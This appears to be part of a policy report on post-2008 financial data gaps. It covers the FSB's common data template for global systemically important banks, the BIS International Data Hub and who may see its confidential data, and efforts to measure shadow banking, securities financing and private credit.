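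Large debts matter as well, because a bank can fail when one big lender refuses to renew its loans. Under the 2011 plan, each bank would report its 50 largest providers of funding, with the amounts split by instrument and by the time left until repayment. By 2016, Tracy was describing the funding list as the top "20 + 20" sources, while the list of credit exposures still had 50 names.

Bonds were harder to include, since a bank often doesn't know who owns the bonds it has issued. A 2013 draft partly addressed this problem by having G-SIBs report their holdings of each other's bonds. If bank B reported owning $2 billion of bank A's bonds, authorities would learn something about A's funding that A might not know. But this method misses holders that are not G-SIBs, such as pension funds.

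The draft template assumed that the first buyer of commercial paper kept it until repayment. IIF, GFMA, TCH and FFI's *Financial Stability Board (FSB) Common Data Template Workshop* (2013), a joint letter from four industry associations, disputed this. It said that the first buyer is typically a broker who resells the paper, and that banks generally have no complete record of who ends up with it. Money market funds are among the buyers, so if the associations were right, the FSB would have trouble using the template to answer its own question about a run on those funds.

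The FSB proposed that banks report their largest exposures and funding sources most often, weekly or monthly, with each report due within three days. Banks would report institution-to-aggregate data quarterly, with each report due within four weeks. Data several weeks old can still help someone track property lending as it builds up over years, but it would be of little use during a weekend like the one before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

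The template also changed after reporting had started. In October 2014 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms and one of the four signatories, commented on a plan for separate forms covering exposures to governments and to clearing houses. The IIF (2014) asked for trial submissions and more time to assess such revisions.

### The negotiation with the banks

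For many of its options, the 2011 consultation asked respondents to rate the additional cost from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant little or no cost, for example because a national supervisor already required similar reports, and 5 meant extremely costly. Some questions were quite narrow, such as how much more it would cost banks to report 60 counterparties instead of 50, or to use eight maturity bands instead of three.

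The 2009 users' conference had called for a ranking by cost and benefit. These scores provided information on cost, but the banks had a reason to give high scores because they would pay for the reporting. The consultation had no matching scale for the benefit to authorities.

The FSB also held workshops with the industry in Basel in May 2012, New York in October 2013 and Basel in May 2015. For the New York meeting, the FSB (2013) invited every bank on its latest list of G-SIBs and planned to circulate a draft beforehand, so that banks could discuss the technical problems with their home authorities.

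Many of the banks' objections concerned the timetable. In their 2013 letter, the four associations asked for banks to have at least twelve months to start reporting their funding after the template was final, rather than the six they understood banks would get. They wanted to begin with no more than ten funding sources and add others only if the data proved useful. They also wanted a trial before the FSB settled the template, so that banks would not build systems for definitions that might change.

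Duplication was another complaint. European banks were already preparing new reports for the European Banking Authority, and the new bank liquidity rules required similar information. The Canadian Bankers Association warned of overlap with its members' monthly reports to their regulator, according to Markets Media's *Banks Push Back On Regulatory Reporting*. The association also argued that authorities should seek accurate and consistent data instead of large volumes that nobody had properly checked.

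Some evidence supported the argument about accuracy. Before the template existed, certain national regulators collected reports on banks' top 20 counterparties. IIF, GFMA, TCH and FFI recalled that these reports were daily at first, until poor data quality forced a change to weekly reporting. The associations proposed monthly funding reports in normal times, with a delay of about two weeks, but accepted that banks had to be able to produce daily figures in a crisis.

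The banks also said the draft asked for information they could not lawfully get. The draft covered some investment funds and other vehicles connected to a bank but not part of its consolidated accounts. Many of these had their own trustees, and in some countries the law prevented the bank from seeing their holdings.

On one point, the industry associations wanted stricter rules than the FSB had drafted. The legal entity identifier is a unique code for each party to financial transactions. The draft let banks use another identifier when a counterparty had no such code, but the associations wanted the FSB to make the code mandatory. They argued that mixing identifiers would make it harder to add up exposures from different banks.

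The most awkward objection for the authorities was that they did not seem to know what they would do with the data. The associations wrote that plans for using the data "remain in a nascent phase". Two and a half years later, Tracy wrote in his slides that it was hard to say whether the most detailed part of the template would change policy debates or supervision, though he and his colleagues believed it would.

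The FSB planned a quantitative impact analysis to test that part of the template, including its instructions, and to identify where banks had difficulty reporting. After the 2015 workshop, David Schraa, regulatory counsel at the IIF, wrote in *Comments on the revised Phase 3 template* (2015) that the test had shown detailed breakdowns of derivatives to be burdensome and of little use to the analysis, and that the FSB had removed them. The revised draft required banks to report only the currency and maturity of bonds they had issued.

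The revised draft required details on up to 35 countries, and only where a bank's position exceeded $2 billion. For some banks this would leave as few as seven to ten countries. Schraa still wanted all banks to start with no more than ten. He also asked the FSB to leave out, at least at first, contingent positions such as guarantees that a bank might have to honour. And he wanted the types of non-bank financial institution merged into one category, although the FSB had considered more detail on them a priority because of shadow banking.

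The banks got some of what they wanted. Tracy reported in May 2016 that collection would begin at least a year after the final guidelines, as the industry had asked, but the template still included contingent exposures. The IIF (2015) had already acknowledged that the revisions dealt with many of its concerns and simplified the template, though it noted that the data requirements remained substantial.

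The derivatives breakdowns that were removed would not have named AIG, even though its trouble came from derivatives, because they gave totals by categories such as country and sector. In the 2011 design, the institution-to-institution data covered derivatives with each of the 50 largest counterparties.

### Plan and delivery

The FSB divided the template into three stages, which it called Phases 1, 2 and 3. (They are separate from the three phases of the DGI as a whole.)

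| Stage | Main content | Proposed date | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Largest credit exposures, plus existing totals by country and sector | End-2012 | March 2013 |
| Phase 2 | Largest sources of funding | End-2013 | 2015 |
| Phase 3 | Detailed balance sheet by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | End-2014 | September 2019 in the United States |

The consultation came about nine months after a draft was due. Phase 1 began only about three months behind the proposed date, as the FSB (2013) announced that April. It built on existing reporting, since some regulators already collected top-20 lists and the country and sector totals came from figures banks already reported for the BIS's statistics. From the start of Phase 1, the data went to a central hub at the BIS, which sent reports to the participating authorities.

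Phase 3 had no comparable head start, and its expected start date kept moving later. In June 2015 Schraa thought banks could begin reporting no earlier than the last quarter of 2016. In May 2016 Tracy expected collection to start in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* then set 30 September 2019 as the end of the first reporting period for American banks, nearly five years after the date proposed in 2011.

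The form in the American notice is FR 2510. Its connection to Phase 3 is a strong inference, based on its matching scope and the phrase "institution-to-aggregate" in its title. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data on Assets and Liabilities*, it covers American G-SIBs and breaks down their assets, liabilities and off-balance-sheet holdings by country, instrument, currency, maturity and sector. It collects detail on the top 35 countries, rather than starting with ten as Schraa proposed.

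The form records positions by the country where the immediate borrower resides. If an American bank lends to a Brazilian company and the company's German parent guarantees the loan, the exposure counts as Brazilian, even though the bank would turn to the parent if the borrower defaulted. In 2011 the FSB also hoped to collect figures based on who bears the final risk. Schraa's letter mentions a separate template for these that the FSB had yet to develop.

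Each home authority had to impose the template under its own country's rules, so Phase 3 had several possible starting dates and could be delayed further after the international design was complete. According to the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022), "a large number of G-SIBs", though not necessarily all, were regularly reporting their common exposures and liabilities. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data* (2025) extends the US form for another three years without changes.

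### Why banks struggled to add up their own exposures

A bank has to identify its 50 largest counterparties before it can report them, and this was difficult. Suppose a bank's London office has a claim of $300 million on one subsidiary of a company, its New York office has $400 million on another, and its Tokyo office has $100 million on a third. The bank's total exposure to the company is $800 million. If the three offices use different computer systems and enter the subsidiaries under different names, the bank may count them as three medium-sized counterparties and leave all of them off its list.

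After the crisis, supervisors found that many large firms had similar problems. The trade publication A-Team Insight quotes a report by the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of national bank supervisors, which found that some firms needed "days or weeks" to add up their risk exposures accurately and completely. Few could do it within one business day. Firms like these would have had to rebuild their systems to report within the three days the FSB proposed, however the template was designed.

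In January 2013 the Basel Committee dealt with the problem directly by publishing its principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting. Under these, banks should be able to combine risk data from the whole group accurately, completely and quickly, in normal times and in a crisis. A bank that improved its systems for either the template or the principles could find the other easier to meet. The FSB had written in 2011 that the template would improve the banks' own risk management.

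The associations wanted to keep the two efforts apart. They argued in 2013 that the G20 had asked the FSB for data on systemic risk and that the Basel Committee was already dealing with the banks' internal practices. Separating them would have clarified the template's purpose without making the banks any more able to complete it. The banks were also adapting their systems to new rules on capital, liquidity and the winding-up of failed banks, often with the same staff and budgets.

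Supervisors have continued to check banks' progress with the principles. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* describes a network of supervisors that monitors compliance and compares methods for enforcing it. A later review covered 31 banks that had been G-SIBs at some point between 2011 and 2021. Finadium's *BCBS warns on gaps in data aggregation and reporting practices* reports the committee's finding that, nearly ten years after the principles came out, the banks were at different stages and all still had work to do to achieve or maintain full compliance.

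## How confidential bank data are pooled and who may see them

A bank can add up its own exposures, but it can't tell how many other banks rely on the same counterparty. That requires comparing figures across banks, which the International Data Hub at the BIS has done for most of the largest banks since 2013.

The hub's first reports grew out of an earlier table by American officials. Hsu (2023) described the table's origins in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*. He was then acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises America's national banks, and had previously worked at the SEC. In the mid-2000s, large dealer banks favoured a trade that seemed to carry no risk. A bank bought a top-rated security that yielded, say, 0.25 per cent, paid 0.15 per cent a year for a credit default swap that covered any loss on the security, and kept the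 remaining 0.10 per cent. On $1 billion of securities, it earned $1 million a year.

Most sellers of this protection were monoline insurers, which specialised in guaranteeing bonds. A bank would lose money only if the security and the insurer both failed, so the trade hardly appeared in the risk reports that senior managers read. Examiners at the SEC and analysts at the New York Fed came across it at about the same time and compared notes. They drew up a table showing how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer.

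Adding up a column could reveal an overstretched insurer. Suppose three banks have each bought $5 billion of protection from an insurer that can pay $8 billion in claims. Each bank is right that the insurer could pay it in full, but the insurer could not pay all three. Hsu called the totals "eye-opening" and believed that nobody had compiled derivatives exposures in this way before.

In 2008 the members of the Senior Supervisors Group were trying to work out their banks' shared exposures to companies such as Lehman and AIG. They agreed to share what each knew about its own banks, using the American table as a model, and later added data on loans, secured borrowing, and payment and settlement services. The BIS took over the group's report when the hub opened, and several of the people who had set it up went to work there.

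### One bank's report, step by step

Suppose a European bank has a large claim on an American insurer and includes it in the list of its 50 largest credit exposures. The bank sends this list to its home authority, the supervisor or central bank of the country where it is headquartered, rather than directly to the BIS. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung 2013) describes the home authorities as the legal and technical gateway for collecting the data. According to Tracy, they are also responsible for the quality of the data they pass on.

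The home authority then sends the data to the hub through a secure channel. Staff at the hub check whether the figures are accurate, complete and on time, and raise any problems with the home authority. They combine the bank's figures with those of the other reporting banks in standard reports, which they send to the participating authorities. The reports name the banks, so a supervisor in another member country could learn that the European bank and, say, six others all had large claims on the same insurer.

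How quickly this happens depends on the data. In 2013 Oung reported a delay of three days for the lists of credit exposures, which the hub received weekly or monthly. The quarterly totals by country and sector took ten weeks, although the FSB had proposed four weeks for such data in 2011. With a ten-week delay, figures for the end of June 2008 would have arrived in the second week of September, about a week before Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

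In 2023 Hsu mentioned only monthly and quarterly datasets, so the weekly reporting may have ended. Tracy wrote that the standard reports went out regularly, but did not say how often.

Hsu reported that 25 G-SIBs and five other large banks, from 11 jurisdictions, contributed to at least one of the hub's datasets. The 25 made up more than 80 per cent of all G-SIBs, so as many as six did not report. A missing bank can still appear in the hub's data if reporting banks lend it enough to put it on their lists. But the hub won't receive the missing bank's own list, so the hub's members may not know who would lose money if one of that bank's borrowers failed.

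Coverage of the detailed balance sheets came later. In October 2021 the IMF and FSB said this reporting had started in all jurisdictions, presumably all those participating in the hub.

### The agreement between the authorities

A memorandum of understanding called the multilateral framework sets the rules for sharing. Banking supervisors and central banks from eleven jurisdictions had signed it by 2016, according to Tracy. It limits the use of confidential information to specific purposes, such as checking whether individual banks are sound (supervision) and looking for dangers to the financial system as a whole (macroprudential work).

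Oung listed reciprocity among the framework's controls. Each authority supplies data on its own banks and receives reports that cover everyone's. This gives authorities a reason to contribute, since each receives more information than it supplies. But a country without a reporting bank has no data to offer in exchange.

The Hub Governance Group, made up of senior officials from the member supervisors, oversees data sharing, checks that members keep to the framework and decides on any changes to it. Each jurisdiction has one vote, however many banks it contributes, and decisions must be unanimous. Staff at the hub serve as the group's secretariat, but the BIS acts as an agent for the authorities and cannot decide by itself who sees the data.

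Unanimity protects each member from having its banks' confidential data shared against its will, but it also lets a single member block any change to the rules. If each of the eleven jurisdictions had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, and they decided independently, the proposal would pass only 57 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 11). With 20 members, the figure would fall to 36 per cent. Authorities discuss proposals and adjust them before voting, so the actual chances are probably higher.

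An authority that wants more than the standard reports has to send the hub a request. If the insurer in the example ran into trouble, an authority might ask how the banks' claims on it had changed over two years. The hub can process such a request once the home authorities have given written consent. Access to raw data, meaning the banks' original figures, also requires prior consent, so the home authorities keep control of the data after handing them over.

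### How access widened

In its 2011 consultation, the FSB expected both supervisors and macroprudential authorities to use the data on named counterparties. But when reporting began in 2013, it announced that reports would go only to the participating national supervisory authorities.

The reason seems to have been at least partly legal. Oung told a conference in June 2013 that legal gateways, which allow an authority to pass on confidential information, were in place for the G-SIBs' home supervisors. Work continued on a version of the framework that might allow sharing with others.

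Tracy's slides of May 2016 tied wider access to the phases of the template. Phase 1 gave access to home supervisors. Phase 2, which added the banks' main sources of funding, extended access to macroprudential authorities in the banks' home countries. Phase 3 was to give international financial institutions with a mandate for financial stability access to aggregate data only.

In consultations in 2015, officials who use the data for policy told the IMF and FSB that they still wanted regular collection and sharing of data on G-SIBs. A year later, the IMF and FSB wrote that the dataset was largely in operation, but that the growing flow of detailed data required substantial further work on confidentiality and legal issues.

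According to Hsu, the IMF, the FSB and the BIS were receiving aggregated monitoring reports by October 2023. The FSB had designed the template, and its plenary, where its members make decisions, was responsible for implementing it. Under the published rules, however, the FSB does not receive the reports that name the banks.

The BIS now describes the terms more narrowly than Hsu did. Confidential reports go to designated staff at the supervisory authorities in the banks' home jurisdictions. Designated staff at selected international institutions receive special reports "from time to time", and only if all of those authorities approve. The special reports contain aggregate data to protect confidentiality. Nobody outside these bodies may have the data.

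This description does not mention macroprudential authorities separately. This may matter little where one central bank does both jobs, but it leaves the position of a separate macroprudential authority unclear. The third phase of the DGI also covers data sharing, but the IMF gives its aim as more timely and detailed official statistics, which is different from widening access to the hub.

The data that the IMF and FSB gained access to are much less useful for tracing how a failure would spread. An IMF economist who sees only totals could not distinguish the ring of four banks in the earlier example from the even spread, while a home supervisor who has the names has a much better chance of doing so.

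### What confidentiality bought

The banks had good reason to worry about who would see their reports. If a newspaper learned that one lender provided a fifth of a bank's short-term funding and was about to withdraw it, other lenders might pull out first, and the leak could cause the failure that the data were meant to help prevent. The lists also name the banks' customers, who have not agreed to let foreign officials see what they owe.

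In their comments on the template, GFMA, an association of financial firms, and the IIF asked the FSB to clarify how authorities would use the data and keep them confidential. They also wanted the FSB to consult on these arrangements.

Governments had a similar concern, because a supervisor that tells foreign authorities about a weakness in one of its banks has to trust them not to warn their own banks to withdraw their funding. Reciprocity helps, because an authority that misused the information could lose its own access, and the authorities it had wronged would hold data on its banks.

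It is hard to know how much confidentiality was needed, since nobody tried pooling the data on looser terms. Even under the strict terms, some G-SIBs were still outside in 2023, when Hsu counted eleven jurisdictions contributing data. Tracy had counted eleven signatory jurisdictions in 2016. The missing banks or their governments may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to confidentiality.

### Who was left out

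Countries that host large foreign banks but have no reporting bank of their own have the strongest complaint. Suppose three foreign G-SIBs provide half of a country's bank lending through local subsidiaries. The country's supervisor can inspect the subsidiaries' books, but those books don't show that all three parents borrow from the same few money market funds. If those funds stopped lending, the parents might all cut back their subsidiaries at once. Authorities in the parents' home countries could anticipate this, but their first duty is to their own financial systems.

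Participants at the 2009 users' conference had complained about a similar problem, and the hub did not solve it for countries outside the group. Some of these countries may learn more through supervisory colleges, where the authorities responsible for one international bank meet to discuss it. The G20 had mentioned these colleges as a possible channel in its original recommendation on links between institutions. But each college covers only one bank, so it is poorly suited to finding a weakness that several banks share.

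Outside researchers were also excluded. Hsu said that analysts had used the hub's data to study derivatives exposures, maturity and currency mismatches, and the risks around clearing houses, among other subjects. Outsiders cannot repeat this work to check it, or test whether anyone could have used the data to foresee a particular bank's troubles. The restriction also makes the hub's usefulness difficult to judge, because most of those who can assess it help to run the hub or supply its data.

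One of Hsu's own examples supports the case for openness. He praised the debate about a popular hedge fund trade, in which a fund buys US government bonds with borrowed money and sells futures contracts on them. He said better data had sharpened the discussion of the risks, and he cited an analysis that the Federal Reserve had published a few weeks earlier. People outside the authorities could join the debate because the analysis was public.

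Hsu recalled that when investors feared a Greek default in 2011, during the European debt crisis, the Senior Supervisors Group's confidential report was the only way for authorities to see banks' full exposures to governments and to each other. European authorities still had to publish figures on banks' holdings of government debt. The confidential report may have given authorities the information they needed, but it could not calm investors, who were not allowed to read it.

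### The defenders' reply, and some possible compromises

Tracy answered that even limited sharing was a large change, because supervisors were used to guarding information about their own banks. He called sharing it across borders a "paradigm shift" that builds trust. He thought that common reports would lead to discussion at higher levels, and that weaknesses would be easier to see because the reports named the banks. Removing the names to allow wider circulation would have deprived supervisors of the information they most needed.

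Hsu argued that the main benefit came less from the reports than from asking and answering questions together. If he is right, sending the reports to more readers would achieve less than the critics hope. But it would also mean that exclusion harms the excluded countries more, because they miss the conversations as well as the reports.

Admitting more members would reduce that drawback. The hub already takes data from five banks that are not G-SIBs, so a country without a G-SIB could perhaps contribute data on its largest domestic bank. Under the present rules, though, every new member would receive both the reports and a veto.

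Tracy also raised the possibility of publishing totals for the whole system. Breaking those totals down by the banks' home country would be risky. If only two banks contributed to a figure, each could subtract its own amount from the total to find the other's, so statisticians often withhold figures with fewer than three contributors. The hub had 30 reporting banks from 11 jurisdictions in 2023, so at least one jurisdiction had fewer than three. A total for all 30 banks would be much safer, provided no single bank dominated it.

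Officials from the G20 and elsewhere discussed other compromises at a workshop on sharing detailed economic and financial data, held in Frankfurt in early 2017. They found that the barriers to sharing included the law, the cost and difficulty of making data anonymous, and the habits of the institutions that held the data. The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics' *Update on the Data Gaps Initiative and the Outcome of the Workshop* (2017) notes that some national authorities treated data as confidential even when they were already on the web.

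The workshop's recommendations included a global aggregator, a body that would see firms' individual figures to combine them correctly but would pass on only the results. The hub already does something like this for the IMF. Another idea was to treat figures as confidential only if the reporting firm asked. This might work for some trade statistics, but most banks would surely ask to keep a list of their largest lenders confidential.

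The workshop also pointed out that the need for secrecy can fade with time. This seems the most promising way for researchers to gain access. A list of a bank's largest exposures from 2013 could do far less damage today than last month's list, and researchers could use it to test whether the hub's data gave early warning of later trouble. The customers on the list might still have a legal right to privacy, and the hub's rules would probably require every member jurisdiction to agree to share it.

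## Shadow banking as a gap without a reporting institution

Every bank that contributes to the hub at the BIS has a home authority that can order it to report, but much of shadow banking has no such authority. Hedge funds, finance companies and vehicles that hold bundled loans can supply credit much as banks do. In 2009, many such entities had no prudential supervisor (an authority that checks whether a firm is financially sound) and no duty to tell anyone what they owned or owed.

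There was no agreed list of shadow banks. The Basel Committee could name the banks it wanted to start with, but the IMF and FSB staffs' definition of shadow banking included products and whole markets as well as institutions. An authority can send a reporting form to a hedge fund, but the repo market has no single institution to complete one.

### The proposal of 1998

In October 1998 the G22 called for a working party of private firms, international bodies and national authorities to work out how to compile and publish data on the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and other institutional investors. The data would be modelled on the BIS's banking statistics, which give totals for lending between countries. The IMF and FSB staffs did not explain why nobody had taken the proposal forward.

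Lehman was an investment bank, so the G22's scheme would have covered firms like it. Published totals would not have shown who stood to lose if Lehman failed, but authorities would have had up to ten years' practice collecting data from such firms.

Recommendation 14 revived the idea cautiously. The staffs wanted a draft template for the largest banks by the end of 2010. For large non-banks, they asked the Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics, a committee of international organisations, to "revisit" the G22's recommendation and examine whether a standard template was feasible. They set no deadline, and the committee had no authority over hedge funds. The staffs expected the legal basis to come from regulators' existing work to extend their reach to more financial firms, which they thought should "eventually provide a basis for improved data".

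### Starting from the national accounts

The FSB found a way to measure non-banks without waiting for a new reporting form or law. It set out a two-step method in 2011 and began sorting non-banks by economic function in 2013. The main data source is national financial accounts, in which statisticians estimate what each sector of an economy owns and owes. Authorities add supervisory and public data where they have them.

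The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) presents the fifteenth annual monitoring exercise, with figures for the end of 2024. It covers 29 jurisdictions that account for more than 90 per cent of world output.

The method begins by subtracting the assets of central banks ($34.1 trillion), banks ($191.3 trillion) and public financial institutions ($21.5 trillion) from global financial assets of $503.7 trillion. The remaining $256.8 trillion, or 51 per cent, belonged to non-banks, including insurers and pension funds. Non-banks' assets had grown by 9.4 per cent in a year, twice as fast as those of banks.

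Subtraction makes it unnecessary to define a shadow bank, because whatever isn't a bank or a public body stays in the total. If a new kind of lender appears, the total should include its assets, provided national statisticians have captured them.

But the $256.8 trillion figure is too broad to guide a supervisor, because most of it has little to do with bank-like lending. A fund that owns only shares, for example, can lose its investors a lot of money without being much like a bank. The next step is therefore to pick out the non-banks that help provide credit in ways that create bank-like risks. They may borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, promise quick withdrawals while holding assets that are hard to sell, use a lot of borrowed money, or pass on credit risk imperfectly.

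National authorities classify these entities by what they do. The resulting total, which the FSB calls the narrow measure, was $76.3 trillion, or about 15 per cent of financial assets.

| Economic function | Typical entities | Assets, end-2024 ($ trillion) | Share of narrow measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooling investors' money in vehicles open to runs | Money market funds, bond funds, credit hedge funds | 58.1 | 76.1% |
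| 2. Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance, leasing and consumer credit companies | 6.1 | 8.0% |
| 3. Market trading that depends on short-term funding | Broker-dealers, securities finance companies | 4.9 | 6.4% |
| 4. Insuring or guaranteeing credit | Credit insurers, monoline insurers | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 5. Providing credit through securitisation | Vehicles that hold bundled loans | 5.3 | 7.0% |
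| Not allocated | Other financial firms | 1.7 | 2.3% |

Sorting by function helps because legal forms differ so much between countries. Chinese banks sell a product called consigned financial planning, which they or their asset management arms run on customers' behalf. It exists only in China and does not count towards the banks' capital requirements. A checklist of American or European fund types would not have included it, yet it makes up 40.6 per cent of China's assets under function 1.

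The narrow measure probably overstates the danger in one respect. Authorities classify each entity as if existing safeguards did not work, so a fund that can limit withdrawals in a panic counts the same as one that can't. The FSB uses this assumption to keep countries' figures comparable. The measure leaves out firms that bank supervisors already cover as part of a banking group, which removes about 61 per cent of broker-dealers' assets.

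### What sector totals hide

The exercise shows how large each part of the non-bank sector is and how fast it is growing. It measures leverage much less well. The FSB compares each type of entity's debts with its assets, but this ratio omits borrowing through off-balance-sheet vehicles and leverage through derivatives. It also averages over all firms of a type, so it can't show whether a few are heavily indebted. Only eight jurisdictions supplied the figures for hedge funds.

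Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and no loans. It deposits $20 million with each of five banks as collateral for total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the fund any gain on a set of shares and the fund pays the bank any loss. Each swap covers $100 million of the same shares. The fund now gains or loses on $500 million of shares, and a 20 per cent fall would lose it all its money. Its debt-to-assets ratio is still zero, and each bank knows about only a fifth of the position. Archegos, an American family office that collapsed in 2021, built its positions through swaps with several banks.

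Assets are also a poor guide to the importance of a firm that sells guarantees. Its importance depends on how much it has promised to pay, which can be many times what it owns. Function 4 has only $142 billion in assets, but it includes monoline insurers, which sold banks a great deal of protection in the years before 2008.

The method also cannot trace losses from one named firm to another. National accounts can show that a country's investment funds have lent to its banks, but not which fund has lent to which bank. Data on cross-border lending are even less detailed, because the BIS's banking statistics typically show a foreign borrower's country but not whether it is a fund, an insurer or some other financial firm.

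Much of the sector's business crosses borders. In the Cayman Islands, the assets of non-banks other than insurers and pension funds are more than 2,800 times the local economy, because funds that invest elsewhere register there. If a fund's managers are in another country, the authority where it is registered may have little access to its transactions. The authority in a country where the fund trades may see only its business there. When British pension funds' leveraged investments ran into trouble in 2022, for instance, funds registered in Ireland and Luxembourg were among those selling British government bonds.

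The figures are also almost a year old when they come out. The FSB published the totals for the end of 2024 in mid-December 2025. This delay matters little for tracking a trend, but the report can't be used to follow a run as it happens.

### Following the transactions

The FSB tried to go further by focusing on transactions. Non-banks often borrow through repo or by lending securities for cash, and hedge funds also borrow from brokers against their portfolios (margin lending). If authorities collect data on these securities financing transactions, they can learn about leverage even when they can't list every firm that uses it.

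One of the most useful items is the haircut, the discount a lender applies to the collateral. If a lender applies a 5 per cent haircut, a fund that buys $100 of bonds can borrow $95 against them and must put up $5 itself. The largest position it can build is therefore:

largest position = own money ÷ haircut

With $10 million of its own, the fund can hold $200 million of bonds at a 5 per cent haircut and $500 million at 2 per cent. If lenders raise the haircut from 2 per cent back to 5, a fund that had borrowed the maximum must find more money or sell $300 million of bonds. Falling haircuts across a market can therefore be a sign that leverage is building, and a sudden rise can force many funds to sell at once.

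In August 2013 the FSB recommended that national authorities collect data on securities financing markets and that the FSB combine the totals every month. After a public consultation, *Standards and processes for global securities financing data collection and aggregation* (2015) set out the final design. The second phase of the DGI included this data collection in its recommendation on shadow banking.

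The design has two tiers. In the first, a national authority gathers transaction details from the trading firms, from clearing houses and other intermediaries, or from a trade repository, which is a central database of transactions. Collecting from intermediaries is convenient because there are few of them, but it misses deals that two firms arrange directly. The authority then adds up the transactions by type of counterparty, country, currency, maturity, collateral and haircut. In the second, it sends these totals to the BIS, which agreed to act as global aggregator on the FSB's behalf.

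The FSB wanted both banks and non-banks to report, including on deals between non-banks, because new practices might appear in those deals first. It also wanted both sides to report most outstanding positions. If a bank lends $50 million to a fund that doesn't report, the bank's report still includes the loan. But when both sides report, the same loan appears twice, possibly in two countries, and authorities have to remove the duplicate.

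In a repo, a firm sells a security and agrees in the same contract to buy it back. Firms can achieve nearly the same result with two separate contracts, one to sell and one to buy back. The standards' definitions cover both forms, partly to give firms less reason to switch between them to avoid reporting.

Even if every country took part, the global figures would not name counterparties. They could show that hedge funds in one country had borrowed heavily from banks in another against a certain kind of bond, but national authorities would still have to find out which funds. Leaving out names avoids some of the legal problems that the data hub faced, but not all. The FSB warned that an authority needs a legal mandate to collect the details. The law might also bar it from using data gathered for bank supervision for another purpose, even as totals.

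Countries were due to begin reporting in 2017 or 2018, after pilot exercises. The collection opened in January 2019, only slightly late, but few countries joined. In a July 2025 work plan, the FSB (2025) listed four participants as of that May. Japan and Mexico reported on all the markets, while Australia and Canada reported only on repo. The FSB blamed the slow progress mainly on missing data, computer systems and legal limits on disclosure and sharing.

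No EU country was among the four, although the European Parliament had adopted a law in October 2015 that required firms to report these transactions to trade repositories. The EU had expected firms to start reporting between mid-2018 and mid-2019. Requiring firms to report within their own jurisdiction evidently does not guarantee that the totals will reach the global aggregator.

The market is too large for four countries' data to give a useful picture. About $16 trillion of repo backed by government bonds was outstanding at the end of 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns of financial stability challenges in repo markets*. In the February 2026 report containing this estimate, the FSB (2026) was still asking authorities to close data gaps and pointing them to the securities financing exercise.

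### Private credit

Private credit is a good test of the FSB's wide net because it grew large after the FSB designed its method. The term usually refers to loans that companies negotiate directly with one non-bank lender or a small group of them. Investment funds make many of these loans, but insurers, pension funds and finance companies also take part, sometimes by buying shares in the funds.

In the FSB's 2025 exercise, authorities identified about $0.5 trillion of private credit, while estimates based on commercial data ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The shortfall arose partly because some authorities supplied no figures. The eight jurisdictions the FSB listed with a breakdown by type of lender did not include the United States or the United Kingdom.

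None of the authorities had a standard definition of private credit in its statistical or regulatory reports. A report might show that a fund held a loan without showing whether the fund had made it or bought it from a bank, and only a loan the fund had made would count as private credit. Some firms also combined private credit with other business, such as buying companies. Most authorities had to rely on proxies.

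Private credit assets were probably in the $256.8 trillion, but nobody could separate them from everything else. The narrow measure did not help, because it excludes most private credit. It selects for the features that made money market funds and securitisation vehicles dangerous in 2008. Many private credit funds lack those features because they borrow little themselves, do not depend on short-term funding and do not let investors withdraw early. Their risks come from other sources, such as heavily indebted borrowers, out-of-date valuations and growing ties to banks and insurers.

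The hindsight problem is more serious here than in any of the original 20 recommendations. The FSB built a method that could cover new kinds of lender, then applied a filter based largely on the last crisis. To its credit, it noticed and reported the problem.

In May 2026 the FSB published its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026), its first report devoted to the subject. Supervisors still struggled to measure banks' exposures, the funds' own leverage and insurers' role, according to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2T private credit market*. American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* reports that definitions also overlapped and some of the information was behind paywalls. The FSB (2026) urged authorities to harmonise their definitions and close the data gaps, noting that private credit at this scale had never been through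 a long economic downturn.

Authorities have made more progress on a smaller market, fintech lending by non-banks, which includes loans made through online platforms. The third phase of the DGI includes a recommendation on this lending, and thirteen jurisdictions supplied figures totaling $75.9 billion for the 2025 monitoring report. That total is about a twentieth of the lower commercial estimate for private credit.

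### The task force on non-bank data

By 2025 the FSB had decided that poor data were holding back the rest of its work on non-banks. It set up a small Nonbank Data Task Force under its own chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. The FSB sorted the difficulties into four kinds:

- Data may not exist or may not reach authorities. Family offices, which invest the wealth of rich families, typically have no duty to report.
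- Data may be of poor quality. Records of derivatives trades often lack the codes that identify the parties or the securities.
- Authorities may not use what they have, because they lack staff, technology or an agreed way to calculate a risk.
- One authority may hold data that another needs but cannot obtain.

The FSB chose leveraged trading in government bond markets as a test case. This includes the hedge fund trade in bonds and futures that Hsu discussed. Hedge funds in many places report to authorities, but mostly quarterly, with long delays and too little detail to show how many funds hold the same position. The FSB planned to report on the test by mid-2026 and then decide whether to extend the work to other areas.

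Private credit was the other area on the shortlist. The FSB preferred bond trading partly because enough data existed to make progress. This is a reasonable way to run a test, but under the original recommendations, work on the gaps with the least existing data also had to wait.

Some of the improvement might come from authorities sharing data they already hold. Some authorities that the FSB surveyed in 2025 thought sharing existing official data would help more than buying additional commercial data, but several said confidentiality rules limited exchanges of detailed data, especially across borders.

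### Definition and legal power before the form

When the FSB designed the bank template, it could concentrate on the form because the Basel Committee's method already determined which banks were globally important, and each of those banks had a supervisor with power over it. Outside the regulatory perimeter (the firms and activities over which regulators have authority), somebody first has to establish a way to identify the important firms and give a supervisor power over them.

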